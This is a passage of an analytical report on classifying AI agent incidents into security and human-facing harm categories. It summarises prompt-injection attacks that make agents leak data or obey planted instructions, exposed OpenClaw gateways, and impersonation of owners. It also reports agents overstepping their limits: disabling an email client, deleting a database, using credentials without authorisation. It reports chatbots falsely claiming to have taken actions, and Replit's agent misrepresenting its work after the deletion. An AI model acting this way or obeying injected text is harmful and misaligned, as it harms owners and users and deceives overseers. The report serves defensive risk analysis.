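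The distinction between security and safety affects how a team should read its test results. A filter that catches 99 of every 100 harmful answers may be very good protection against accidents. But an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until one gets through, and security researchers often regard a defence as broken after a single successful attack. Qi and colleagues argue that it is also a mistake to dismiss such filters because attackers can bypass them, since the filters still prevent accidental harm. A single pass rate for "safety and security" would hide the difference between protection against accidents and protection against attackers.

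Separating security from safety also fits the staff and rules that organisations already have. Security teams know how to model threats and defend against attackers who adapt. Safety work more often requires knowledge of the people an agent affects and the setting in which they use it. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on agent security in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common position in the replies, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was to extend existing frameworks instead of building a new regime. Companies that have already organised their compliance work around those frameworks have an interest in keeping them, so the replies are better evidence of what companies want than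 of what works. NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

The presence of an adversary may also affect legal liability. Qi and colleagues suggest that, under US law, a company with no guardrails could be liable when its model causes harm. If the company followed best practice and users deliberately broke through its guardrails, a court might find that their actions broke the causal link between the company and the harm. They stress that the law is unclear, but a company would still want its records to show whether somebody attacked the system.

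There is also some evidence that security gets overlooked when it isn't treated as a separate category. The US Food and Drug Administration already had risk-management rules for the safety of medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity. Congress passed legislation on the subject in 2022. Qi and colleagues also searched a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. A word count is crude evidence, and the medical device example is more convincing.

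In practice, the line between security and safety can depend on who handles the work. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a programme that pays outside researchers to report safety problems, alongside its existing one for security. Researchers report ways to gain access beyond their permissions to the security programme. They report prompt injections that make somebody's agent leak private information to the safety programme, although these are security matters under both tests in the table. OpenAI says it may move reports between the two programmes "depending on scope and ownership".

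The safety programme accepts an injection only if it works at least half the time. This is a reasonable way to exclude flukes, but it is closer to average-case than worst-case thinking. An injection that works one time in ten would not qualify, even though an attacker who sent it to a thousand agents could expect about a hundred leaks.

### The case for one scheme

A single agent failure often involves both security and safety. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a badly configured tool that leaks sensitive information, which leads to identity theft. Safety flaws can also weaken security. Lin and colleagues class being too trusting as a safety flaw and point out that it makes an agent easier for an attacker to manipulate.

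Separate teams may each leave such a case to the other, particularly if they use different tests. With the deleted orders, a security team using the adversary test would find no intruder and close the case. A safety team using the damage test would find that nobody was hurt and close it too. Both teams would have applied their tests correctly. With the planted wrong dose, both teams would claim the case, which wastes time but is much less dangerous than both ignoring it.

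Qi and colleagues describe a similar gap in policymaking. Academics may call for "AI safety" rules, assuming these include security, while policymakers who are used to separating the terms write rules that leave security out. Qi and colleagues recommend stating both objectives explicitly. A single scheme can do this if its name and contents make clear that it covers attacks as well as accidents.

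Analyzing security and safety separately can also produce conflicting requirements. Lin and colleagues note that making a system more transparent helps people find and fix its mistakes but may show attackers its weaknesses. Training a model to resist attacks may make it less accurate or less fair to ordinary users. A team that considers both security and safety can settle these conflicts during design, when changes are easier to make.

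Ghosh and colleagues, of the chip company NVIDIA and the AI security company Lakera, try to connect security and safety. They define safety as preventing or reducing unacceptable outcomes for people, organisations or society, "whether accidental or adversarial". They define security as protection against adversarial compromise, covering confidentiality, integrity and availability, plus authenticity (verifying who or what is acting) and non-repudiation (keeping records that nobody can later deny). Safety is therefore the wider category, and security failures are one cause of safety harms. For example, an attacker who poisons an agent's memory causes a security failure, which leads to a safety harm when the agent makes an unsafe decision as a result.

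Under this arrangement, a payment triggered by an injection does not have to be classified as only a security or only a safety problem, because the injection and the user's lost money are different stages of one incident. The arrangement also changes how teams rate severity. Ghosh and colleagues consider the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the industry standard for rating software flaws, suitable for flaws in a single component but insufficient for harm to users. A small flaw in how one tool passes on untrusted data could lead to serious harm several steps later.

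However, the paper uses the terms inconsistently. It first treats safety and security as parallel categories, then treats safety as an umbrella term that includes security, and later says it will use the two interchangeably. Its definition of security requires an adversary, but its examples of lost availability include an agent stuck in an endless loop, which can happen without one. A company that borrows the framework should adopt only the umbrella definition.

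Ghosh and colleagues also go back to separating security from safety when they test their framework. Their dataset of 10,796 recorded runs of an NVIDIA research assistant has a security part, which covers attacks on the system, and a safety part, which covers attempts to make it produce harmful content. Both parts consist mostly of attacks, with only 200 benign runs in each. The dataset can show how well defences work against attackers, but it is much less useful for studying an agent that deletes the wrong table during ordinary use, even though the umbrella definition includes that case.

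*AgentDoG* cites this framework as an example of treating security and safety separately, which is only partly fair given the umbrella definition. The Shanghai laboratory objects that security labels describe threats and the properties a system should protect, while safety labels describe harm to people, organisations or society. One case can therefore get both labels, and an engineer can't learn exactly what went wrong from either. The laboratory uses "safety" for everything and keeps the information about attackers in its risk-source label. The argument is sensible but, like the laboratory's case for three labels, untested.

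### STPA-Sec and preventing losses

Over a decade ago, system-safety engineers made a more radical argument for treating safety and security together. They proposed STPA-Sec, a security extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis described in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. In their view, both fields exist to prevent losses, and a nuclear plant has to prevent a release of radioactivity whether a valve sticks or a saboteur opens it. Investigators may never discover what the person responsible intended. Designers also cannot control attackers, just as they cannot control the wind in the handbook's example.

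In STPA-Sec, analysts follow the same steps for safety and security until the last one. They first list the losses and hazards, in the engineers' sense of those words, then map what controls what and look for commands that would be dangerous. In the last step, they work out why a dangerous command might occur and add an adversary's deliberate actions to the possible causes.

For the deleted orders, the loss is the company's order records. The method has four standard ways for a command to be dangerous, and all of them apply here:

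- The agent issues a delete command for live records.
- It fails to make a backup that it should have made.
- It starts deleting before the backup has finished.
- It carries on deleting after the test records have gone.

The analysts would consider causes only after that. The agent might mistake the live database for a test copy, or an attacker might plant a note saying that it is one. Either way, the agent acts on a false picture of the system. The engineers who developed STPA-Sec see the same pattern in Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges. The automated controller acted as if the centrifuges were spinning more slowly than they were, and sped them up. A database setting that blocks bulk deletion of live records would help protect the orders against both the mistake and the planted note.

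Security practitioners reasonably reply that attackers look for ways round a control. Somebody who wants the orders gone might first get the agent to switch the setting off, and an analysis of honest mistakes could easily miss this. Qi and colleagues argue more generally that a system is only as secure as its weakest link, and that past failures are a poor guide to what an adversary will try next. STPA-Sec also treats the adversary's actions as critical, but it doesn't start with a list of threats, because such a list can never be complete and the weaknesses those threats exploit are probably far fewer. The two sides therefore disagree largely about when to consider the adversary.

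*SAFE and Secure*, a paper on another method of hazard analysis, offers a compromise by combining an adversary model from security and a list of ordinary faults into one set of error "effects". It separates an error's immediate effect on a component from its cause, so an analyst can trace the effect of a false database label through the system without first deciding who wrote it.

There was little evidence for STPA-Sec when its developers made their argument. They had only begun to apply it to cybersecurity, and a formal comparison with teams using conventional security analysis was unfinished. Engineers who later used it reported limitations, especially for systems organised around data flows, and proposed an extension. An agent that reads email and writes to databases is at least partly such a system. STPA-Sec seems a good way to find controls that help against both accidents and attacks,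 but a company would still need people to test the agent by attacking it.

### Security breaches without an attacker

The adversary test is especially hard to apply to agents because they can breach security without an outside attacker. A conventional program might leak data because of a bug, but it won't search for a password the way an agent with a goal and some tools might, as in the last row of the table.

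NIST's request for information lists three kinds of security risk: attacks on models, deliberately planted back doors, and the risk that an uncompromised model may still threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity. An example of the third is "specification gaming", in which a model satisfies the literal wording of its goal in a way nobody wanted. NIST therefore defines security risks by the damage they could do, whether or not there is an attacker.

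One way to keep the adversary test is to treat the agent itself as the adversary. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, describes agents as a potential "synthetic insider threat". Like a dishonest employee, an agent has legitimate access, so defences against outsiders don't stop it. It could also gather data and credentials through many small steps, each allowed by its permissions. The comparison helps in choosing controls, because companies already limit each employee's access and watch for unusual patterns in how it is used.

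The term "insider threat" is less useful for sorting incidents. It usually implies something about an employee's motives, and an analyst cannot tell from logs whether an agent had anything comparable. An agent that used an employee's password while preparing a sales report may have been pursuing a goal against its owner's wishes, or it may have treated the password as one more piece of information for the report. The access is the same in both cases, so an analyst who has to decide whether the agent was an adversary will probably have to guess.

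Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) goes further and argues that unreliable behaviour is a security vulnerability even when the agent has no bad goal and there is no adversary. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times, and found that the same agent often produced different outcomes under identical conditions. Across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy improved steadily but reliability improved only slightly. Larger models were sometimes less consistent because they had more ways of approaching a task.

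The findings support the claim that agents can cause damage without an attacker, although they come from benchmarks rather than incidents in companies. Classifying unreliable behaviour as a security vulnerability is harder to defend. In one of the researchers' examples, an airline agent approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts and refuses it in the other two. They call this a security vulnerability because the agent enforces the airline's policy inconsistently. By that standard, almost any error in applying a rule would be a security matter, and the category would no longer help anyone decide who should deal with the error. A narrower rule would count unreliable behaviour as a security matter only when it exposes, corrupts or blocks access to data or systems.

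The Princeton researchers also say that existing cybersecurity frameworks don't fully cover these failures, and they recommend borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and car safety. One car safety standard deals with vehicles that behave dangerously even though every component works as designed. An agent that uses a valid password it shouldn't have is a similar case. A security team may therefore be responsible for such a failure and still need a safety engineer's methods to prevent another.

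### Which test to use for which decision

The damage test is better for sorting hazards and assigning incidents because people can choose a category before investigating the cause, and need not change it afterward. The test also puts the agent with the borrowed password clearly under security, regardless of what the agent was trying to do.

The adversary test is more useful for deciding what to do next. If somebody planted the instruction, the company has to close off the route they used, look for other victims and expect another attempt. If nobody did, it can concentrate on the agent's instructions, permissions and reliability. Whether there was an adversary also determines if average results are good enough when testing a repair, and it may affect who is liable.

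Users of the ARC Framework can apply both tests without adding anything to it. The hazard table is already split by the damage test, and the failure mode "external manipulation" marks cases that involve an adversary. If separate teams handle the two halves of the table, both should use the damage test to decide who takes a case. The deleted orders would then go to the security team even though there was no intruder. The wrong dose would go to the safety team even if somebody had planted it, and that team would need help from security to find out how it was planted.

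## The four security categories: data, application, infrastructure and identity

A case that falls in the security half of the ARC table under the damage test still has to be assigned to one of four categories: data, application, infrastructure and network, or identity and access management. Most IT departments will be familiar with these categories, but a single agent can easily cross all four because it reads files, runs programs, uses a network and logs in with an account.

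Much of the recent evidence comes from OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects a language model to email, files, messaging apps and the command line. It became hugely popular in January 2026. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break six agents built on OpenClaw. The paper notes that when OpenClaw runs on a personal computer, it can by default access every file, credential and service on that computer. Findings about OpenClaw therefore probably overstate the danger from a company agent with narrower permissions.

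### Data

A case belongs in the data category if information is exposed, corrupted, deleted or held for ransom. Exposure means that people can read information they have no right to see. Corruption makes information wrong, and ransom means that an attacker has locked it and wants money to unlock it.

In most software, a programmer has decided in advance where each piece of data can go. A payroll program prints salaries on payslips and cannot email them to a customer. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, points out that agents lack this restriction. Anything an agent's language model reads can appear in anything it writes, including a message or a command to another program.

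An agent can leak data without any attacker. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied public reports of OpenClaw's security problems and reconstructed one of them with dummy passwords. In that case, a user asks the agent to debug a project. The agent searches the configuration files for the fault, finds some access keys and includes them in its answer. The keys are now in the chat history and may also have reached the company that runs the model.

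Leaks become much more likely when an agent has private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Suppose an agent can open a company's contracts, receives email from the public and writes replies. If a stranger's email contains an instruction to attach a contract, the agent may follow it, because the model cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions from other text. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of leak.

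The outgoing channel may be hard to spot. Kim and colleagues describe agents that put a web link in an answer. If the chat window loads the link automatically, it sends a request to the server in the link, and the address can contain the stolen text. A company could ban its agent from sending email and still leave this channel open.

Agents also create new sensitive data. OpenClaw often stores its intermediate reasoning in unencrypted files on the user's computer, according to *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026). Those files may contain raw access keys or a psychological profile of the user.

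Some test results suggest that attackers can steal data through an agent more easily than they can do damage. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested 205 attacks on a variant called QClaw, and 113 succeeded. Attempts to obtain credentials, such as passwords and keys, succeeded 85.7% of the time, and attempts to send data out succeeded 80% of the time. Attempts to do damage, for example by tampering with critical data or trapping the agent in repeated operations, succeeded 13.3% of the time.

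These percentages depend on which attacks the researchers chose. They tried 13 kinds of attack an average of 16 times each, so one more or one fewer success would typically change a percentage by about six points. The results also cover only attacks, and PocketOS lost its database and backups with no attacker involved. Backups therefore still need attention even if destructive attacks rarely succeed.

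### Application

A failure belongs in the application category if it affects a particular program rather than the information that program holds. The program may stop working, serve a purpose its owner never intended, acquire a back door (a hidden way in), or use up computing time for somebody else's benefit.

Agents make such failures more likely because they can reconfigure other programs and write and run code. In one case from Shapira and colleagues, an agent was trying to keep some information confidential but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client. The agent could no longer handle email, and it had not properly checked that the information was gone.

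The code an agent runs is also hard to screen. AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, had a list of permitted commands but checked only the first word of each line against it. A harmful command would therefore pass if it followed a permitted one on the same line. An attacker could exploit this, and Kim and colleagues note that the model might also write such a line unprompted while working on a complicated task.

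A back door into an agent can consist of ordinary text. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that keeps the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer. Researchers hid an instruction in a web page, and an OpenClaw agent that read the page ran a script. The script added instructions to the text the agent would receive at the start of later tasks, which let the researchers send the agent commands from their own server. A scan for malicious programs might miss the added text because it is not a program.

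In a more conventional example from ARC, a coding agent inserts a back door into an internal application, which lets an attacker enter remotely. The back door may have no visible effect for months, so an organisation that records an application failure only when a program stops working would miss it.

### Infrastructure and network

Infrastructure is whatever several programs share, such as servers, cloud accounts and the network between them. It can become overloaded, and an attacker can intercept traffic or take over one machine and use it to reach others (lateral movement). A case belongs under infrastructure if shared machines or connections slowed down, stopped or gave somebody a path they should not have had.

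Overload is the most obvious of these dangers in agents, because an agent can repeat a failing step far more often than a person would. Shapira and colleagues saw agents get stuck in loops, consume resources without limit and cause denial of service. Kim and colleagues add that the harm may be financial. If a cloud provider supplies more capacity whenever the agent requests it, the system keeps running and the owner learns of the overload only when the bill arrives.

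Interception is also more dangerous when agents work together. Khoo and colleagues list attacks in which an attacker reads, alters or replays the messages agents send each other. These messages often contain instructions in ordinary language, so changing one sentence may change what the next agent does.

The exposed OpenClaw instances of early 2026 show how an agent can give outsiders a path into a computer. OpenClaw's gateway, the program that connects the model to its tools and messaging apps, should by default accept connections only from the machine it runs on. Many people made it reachable from the public internet, either deliberately or through a configuration mistake. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a report by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 21,639 reachable instances on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as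 misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported that the count was above 135,000 by 12 February. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way of classifying agents, cites more than 500,000 for late March.

Censys found that most instances still required a token, a kind of digital key, for access, so an instance could be reachable without having been compromised. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* mentions more than 1,800 instances that leaked access keys and other credentials in the first week.

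Estimates of how many instances were vulnerable vary widely. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that 35.4% of the deployments it observed were vulnerable. *ASTELD*'s figures imply about 3%, since they include just over 15,000 instances that attackers could exploit directly by known methods. The two sources may have used different definitions, and OpenClaw fixed one serious flaw at the end of January, so later instances may have been safer. Several of these figures also come from companies that sell security services and have some interest in large numbers.

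MITRE describes how a security researcher found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw control panels. The researcher read credentials for connected applications in OpenClaw's configuration file, then used the chat window to make the agent run its own tools. This gave the researcher root access, or full control, inside the container, the closed-off environment in which the agent ran. An attacker could have used the same credentials to get into the connected services.

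SecurityScorecard concluded that the immediate risk from OpenClaw was access and exposed infrastructure, not autonomy. That seems right for these instances, since an attacker could take over an agent that was working properly. It would describe PocketOS poorly, because there the agent itself did the damage.

### Identity and access management

The three main identity failures are gaining control of a system without permission, pretending to be someone else, and escalating privileges, as when an account that can only read files acquires an administrator's powers. A case belongs under identity if a person or program used a name or permission it had no right to.

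Agents complicate identity because they nearly always act for somebody else. The user delegates authority to the agent by letting it use some of the user's permissions for a purpose. Kim and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The user can grant particular permissions directly, or a separate service can issue a token that lets the agent act on the user's behalf. Either kind of access can expire after a set time.

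An agent may work under its user's identity, have one of its own or receive a new one for each task. If an agent logged in as its user deletes a file, the records will show that the user deleted it, and someone investigating the incident may have no way to tell which of them did.

An agent can also have permission to do something without the authority to do it. Permission is what the system lets the agent do, while authority is what somebody has allowed it to do on their behalf. An agent with a company credit card may be able to spend £10,000 even though its manager set a limit of £500. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes an identity scheme for agents, classes such overspending, using a permission nobody granted, and continuing to act after the allotted time as elevation of privilege.

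This wider definition would place the Meta agent's unapproved post in the identity row of the ARC table. The agent gained no new permissions, so it did not escalate its privileges in ARC's sense, but it did exceed its authority if Meta required approval before posting. But an agent that misunderstands almost any instruction has arguably exceeded its authority, so the row could fill up with ordinary mistakes. A company could avoid this by counting only breaches of explicit limits, such as a budget, a deadline or a required approval.

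### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Suppose a company's HR agent can read everyone's salary but an intern cannot. The intern's agent asks the HR agent for a manager's salary "for the budget report", and the HR agent looks it up and replies. The salary database allows the lookup because the HR agent has valid permission. Nobody has stolen a password or changed a setting, so the access log looks normal. To prevent the leak, the system would need to check what the intern may see as well as what the HR agent may see.

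In a group of agents, one usually assigns tasks to the others. If an attacker compromises one of the others, that agent can claim a role or permission it does not have, and the coordinating agent may act on the claim without checking it. Conventional software has the same problem, but Microsoft points out that an attacker can confuse an agent with ordinary language. For high-risk uses, Microsoft recommends giving each agent a credential that others can verify cryptographically, and rejecting any role an agent claims without proof.

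Verified identities would stop a false claim of this kind, but not the leak in the HR example, because the intern's agent never gave a false identity. Preventing that leak requires a rule about whose permissions apply when one agent asks another for help.

Shapira and colleagues found that agents sometimes obeyed people other than their owners. In one test, a researcher posed as an agent's owner. The agent noticed the deception in the channel it was already using, but the same trick worked in a different channel. The researchers had given the agents unrestricted use of the command line and were looking for single examples of failure. Their cases therefore show that such attacks are possible, but not how common they are. They also report failed attempts, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email.

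### Rules for the borders

Many cases fit more than one category. Akhond and colleagues attached 521 labels to 342 Reddit posts and GitHub issues about OpenClaw, or about 1.5 each, and one post received five. Their labels come from a standard list of software weaknesses and describe what was wrong with the system rather than the resulting damage, but types of damage overlap in much the same way. Khoo and colleagues' draft register does not list hazards for its 46 risks, so a company that wants to count cases by category will have to assign the labels itself and will need a rule for each common overlap.

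Khoo and colleagues tag deleted tables as both data and application, and a program does usually fail when its records disappear. A simple rule is to file the case under data if restoring the records would also restore the program, and under application if the program itself needs repair. PocketOS would then count as a data failure, but its 30-hour outage would not appear in the application totals, so whoever is responsible for keeping services running would underestimate downtime. Recording the hours of downtime in a separate field would solve this.

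Khoo and colleagues again tag an overloaded database as both application and infrastructure. A company could file the case under application if only the program the agent was using slowed down, and under infrastructure if other programs on the same servers slowed down too.

This rule makes comparisons harder, because the same mistake by the same agent can get different labels at different companies. A small firm that runs everything on one server would file almost every overload under infrastructure. The label has little effect on the remedy, though, since Khoo and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's requests for both overloaded databases and overloaded systems.

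ARC puts eavesdropping under infrastructure, although eavesdroppers usually want information. A company could keep an eavesdropping case there until it has evidence that somebody read or altered particular messages, and then move it to data. Eavesdroppers often leave no such evidence, so the company would probably undercount data cases.

A leaked credential can quickly turn a data problem into an identity problem, as a flaw in OpenClaw shows. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, a malicious web page could make OpenClaw's control panel send out the user's authentication token. The attacker could then use the token to connect to the user's gateway, turn off its safety controls and run commands.

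Losing the token is a data failure, and using it is an identity failure. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) adds that OpenClaw closely links the gateway's token check to control over what the agent executes, so whoever holds the token can do far more than read messages.

The company could therefore file a leaked credential under data until an intruder uses it, and under identity after that. This rule depends on good logs. If nobody can tell whether an intruder used the credential, the case will stay under data and may look less serious than it is. Under either label, somebody should cancel the credential immediately. That is normally the identity team's job, so the team should hear about every leaked credential.

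ARC's identity row includes "impersonation of credible roles" but does not specify who is deceived, which leaves unclear whether impersonation is an identity hazard or a human-facing harm. An impostor might fool a login system with a forged token, or an accounts clerk with a message that appears to come from the chief executive. Sorting by who was fooled works badly for agents, because people can deceive an agent in ordinary language much as they would a clerk.

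Impersonation cases are better sorted by what the impostor obtained. If the impostor gained access to a system or control of it, the case goes under identity. Cases where the impostor got money, made someone believe something false or won a favourable decision go under one of the categories for harm to people.

An old flaw in AutoGPT is a hard case for this rule. A malicious web page could contain hidden codes that changed what appeared on the operator's screen, and so trick the operator into approving a harmful command. The attacker would deceive a person but gain control of a computer, so the case would go under identity. The rule has a drawback here too, because training staff to recognise impostors would help against both the screen trick and the message to the clerk, but the two cases would be in different halves of the table. A reader who looked at only one half would underestimate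 the training's value.

### Why identity differs from the other three

Data, applications and infrastructure can be damaged, while identity usually describes how somebody gained access to them. An intruder who has just logged in with an administrator's password may not have harmed anything yet, but can now read the company's files, alter its programs or shut down its servers.

ATLAS reflects this difference by arranging attacks according to what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage. In the OpenClaw investigation, "credential access" and "privilege escalation" are separate stages from "exfiltration" (getting data out) and "impact" (which includes destroying data). ARC puts the stages of an attack and its results in the same column.

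If an intruder uses a stolen token to copy customer records, the incident belongs to both the data and identity categories. Almost every serious break-in will involve a similar overlap, which affects how incidents are counted. The most useful primary label is the category that was damaged, with identity recorded separately as the route. Identity should be the primary label only when investigators have confirmed unauthorised access but found no further damage.

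A case could then change labels twice, from data when the token leaks, to identity when somebody uses it, and back to data when the customer records turn up elsewhere. It is simplest to leave a case out of the totals until its investigation ends. The identity total will also look small, even if better access controls would have prevented many incidents under other headings. A company that uses these figures to set its security budget should therefore count routes as well as primary labels.

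GovTech Singapore's example of an identity hazard is one exception. An agent with read-only access exploits a badly configured login system to become an administrator, and then creates unauthorised user accounts. This damages the identity system itself, because the company's list of who may do what is now wrong and somebody will have to check every account on it. Such damage is a good reason to keep identity as a category, and so is the need for somebody to be responsible for the repairs.

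### Grouping risks by the component attacked

Kim and colleagues organise agent security differently, describing seven risks that they say are grouped by the components attackers can target. The last three correspond to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The right-hand column of this table compares the risks with the ARC categories.

| Risk in Kim and colleagues' survey | Nearest ARC security category |
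|---|---|
| R1: Many routes by which untrusted text and data can enter | None, because it describes a cause |
| R2: Following an attacker's instructions | None, because it describes a cause |
| R3: Data that can flow from any input to any output | None, because it describes a cause |
| R4: Invented information and other model mistakes | None, because it describes a cause |
| R5: Leakage of private data | Data |
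| R6: Unauthorised or unintended actions, and corrupted data | Data or application, and sometimes identity |
| R7: Drained resources and denial of service | Application or infrastructure |

The list of seven risks does not include identity. Kim and colleagues treat identity management and access control as defences against R5, R6 and R7, which fits the view that identity is mostly a route to other damage. They also found that all six open-source agents they examined lacked identity management. A company that used only the seven risks as its incident categories might overlook this weakness, because it would have no category for an unauthorised login that had not yet led to other damage.

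The seven risks avoid some of ARC's border problems. An overloaded database is R7, however many programs share the server. ARC puts leaked and deleted records together under data, while the seven risks separate them into R5 and R6. This distinction is useful because a backup can restore a deleted table but can't undo a leak. But R6 is very broad. It includes both a corrupted database and an unauthorised purchase, which would probably go to different teams.

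Kim and colleagues' scheme also makes it easier to record how an attack developed. They trace EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, from an untrusted document (R1) through uncontrolled data flow (R3) to leaked data (R5). In the ARC table, the same attack would simply appear under data.

The earlier steps matter when a company decides whether it has fixed a problem. Kim and colleagues studied five flaws in AutoGPT and found that every patch dealt with the consequences. For example, one flaw let an attacker overwrite a configuration file, so the developers made the file read-only. An attacker could still use a malicious web page to give the agent instructions that targeted something else. A register that recorded only the damaged file would show the problem as solved. Users of the ARC Framework can avoid this mistake by keeping the entry for external manipulation open after the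 file is safe.

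## The human-facing categories: danger to users, deception, discrimination and crime

The safety half of the ARC table covers human-facing harm, which reaches a person through what an agent says or does. Its five categories closely resemble the headings of a chatbot's content policy. Two have "content" in their names, and most of the rest is about false information or bad advice. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) note in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that benchmarks already test how well language models refuse to write hate speech or advise on crime, and ARC has a category for each.

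GovTech Singapore gives one example for each of the five categories. In three of them, the agent only provides content: a violent image, advice to stop taking a medicine, or instructions for making controlled substances. In the other two, it takes an action, posting false news stories in one and ranking job candidates in the other.

The draft register by Khoo and colleagues has a similar emphasis. It lists eight consecutive risks about what an agent generates or publishes, such as toxic text, unqualified medical advice and inaccurate promises. Many of the controls it recommends for these risks are guardrails that screen requests and answers. None of the 46 entries is about biased decisions, although the paper names hiring as a use where mistakes can have serious consequences.

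A guardrail that screens text can catch a slur, but it is much less likely to stop an agent from cancelling a patient's prescription by mistake, because the harmful output is an ordinary request to a pharmacy's computer. A company that applies these categories to agents therefore has to consider what each would look like as an action.

### Compromised user safety

This category includes harm from an agent's actions as well as from inaccurate information. In GovTech Singapore's example, a medical agent tells a patient to stop taking an essential medicine because of a drug interaction it has invented.

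Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* reports a similar allegation about ChatGPT. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents are suing OpenAI and allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her medication, hide the plan from her doctors and dismiss potentially serious symptoms. OpenAI described the case as heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. The case concerns a chatbot rather than an agent.

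When an AI only gives advice, the patient may ignore it or a doctor may notice the mistake before it causes injury. If Wan's parents are right, ChatGPT made a doctor less likely to notice by encouraging her to hide the plan. An agent with access to the pharmacy could also remove the patient's chance to refuse, because the patient might not learn of the cancelled prescription until the tablets ran out. IMDA's example of a wrong medical appointment is similar, since the patient gets no advice to question.

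An agent's tone may also affect safety. Business Standard describes a study, published in *Nature* in April 2026, in which researchers trained five models to sound warmer and friendlier. The models then did worse on several tasks, including medical knowledge, and were more likely to endorse false beliefs. A company that makes its agent friendlier should probably repeat its safety tests.

A case belongs under user safety if the agent's words or actions injured someone or created a real chance of injury. This includes near misses, such as when a patient receives dangerous advice but ignores it. Psychological harm needs a threshold so that conversations that are merely irritating don't qualify. A company could require some sign of an effect, such as the person seeking help or changing their behavior. Financial loss alone would not count, because the definition mentions only physical and psychological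 harm.

### Misrepresentation

Misrepresentation covers false information that spreads or goes uncorrected. GovTech Singapore gives the example of a social media agent that posts invented quotations from political candidates. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, so an investigator only has to check whether a statement was false.

The definition of user safety also includes inaccurate information, so the invented drug interaction fits both categories. A simple rule is to file a false statement under user safety if it put a particular person in danger, and under misrepresentation otherwise. A false dose given to a patient would then be a user safety case, and false pension advice that costs a customer money would be misrepresentation. This separates cases that an engineer trying to reduce invented facts needs to see together. A separate yes-or-no field for false information would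 let the engineer find them all without counting any case twice.

Agents can also misrepresent what they have done. The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini* describes a lawsuit against Google by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide. According to the complaint, the Gemini chatbot convinced Gavalas that it was a conscious being in captivity and that he had to free it. It allegedly told him that it had broken into a government file server. When he sent it a photograph of a licence plate, it allegedly replied that it was running the number, then told him that the people in the car had followed him home.

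According to the complaint, Gavalas drove for more than 90 minutes, with knives and tactical gear, to intercept a lorry near Miami airport, but no lorry came. Under the rule above, the case belongs in user safety because the false statements allegedly endangered him. It also shows how much a false claim to have taken an action can strengthen a false belief. Users have even more reason to believe such a claim when it comes from an agent that really can search databases and send messages.

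Investigators can check an agent's claims about its work against the logs. If an agent reports that it has issued a refund and the payment system has no record of one, the agent has misrepresented its work. The misleading responses from Replit's agent after it deleted a database would fit here too, although the deletion was a data failure.

The misrepresentation and data categories overlap when an agent writes a false figure into a company's records. The case could go under data if the main repair is to correct the record, and under misrepresentation if the company also has to correct what people believe. A wrong stock figure would then be a data failure if only other software reads it, but misrepresentation if it appears in a statement to investors.

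The draft register includes one form of deception that the definition doesn't clearly cover. Recipients of an official message may wrongly think a person wrote it, even if everything in it is accurate. A company that wants to record these cases should add "or misleads people about who wrote a message" to its own definition. Impersonation to gain access to a system would stay in the identity category.

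### Discriminatory or hateful content

ARC puts hate speech, slurs and biased decisions in one category. GovTech Singapore's example is a hiring agent that ranks candidates with ethnic minority names below identical candidates with majority-culture names. Even if the ranking contains no offensive words, it harms candidates who don't get an interview and may never find out why.

IMDA's heading for the same problem, "biased or unfair actions", better describes what an agent does. It also points to a different remedy, since a filter that blocks slurs would not detect a biased ranking.

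One way to find this kind of bias is to change a candidate's name and keep everything else the same. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models this way. The researchers created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of about 6,000 real US job postings. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to offering each candidate a phone interview.

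The gap in interview rates between White-named and Black-named candidates is (*b* − *c*)/*N*, where *b* is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate got an interview, *c* is the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, and *N* is the total number of pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, the gap was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. An earlier field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large companies found a gap of 1.6 points.

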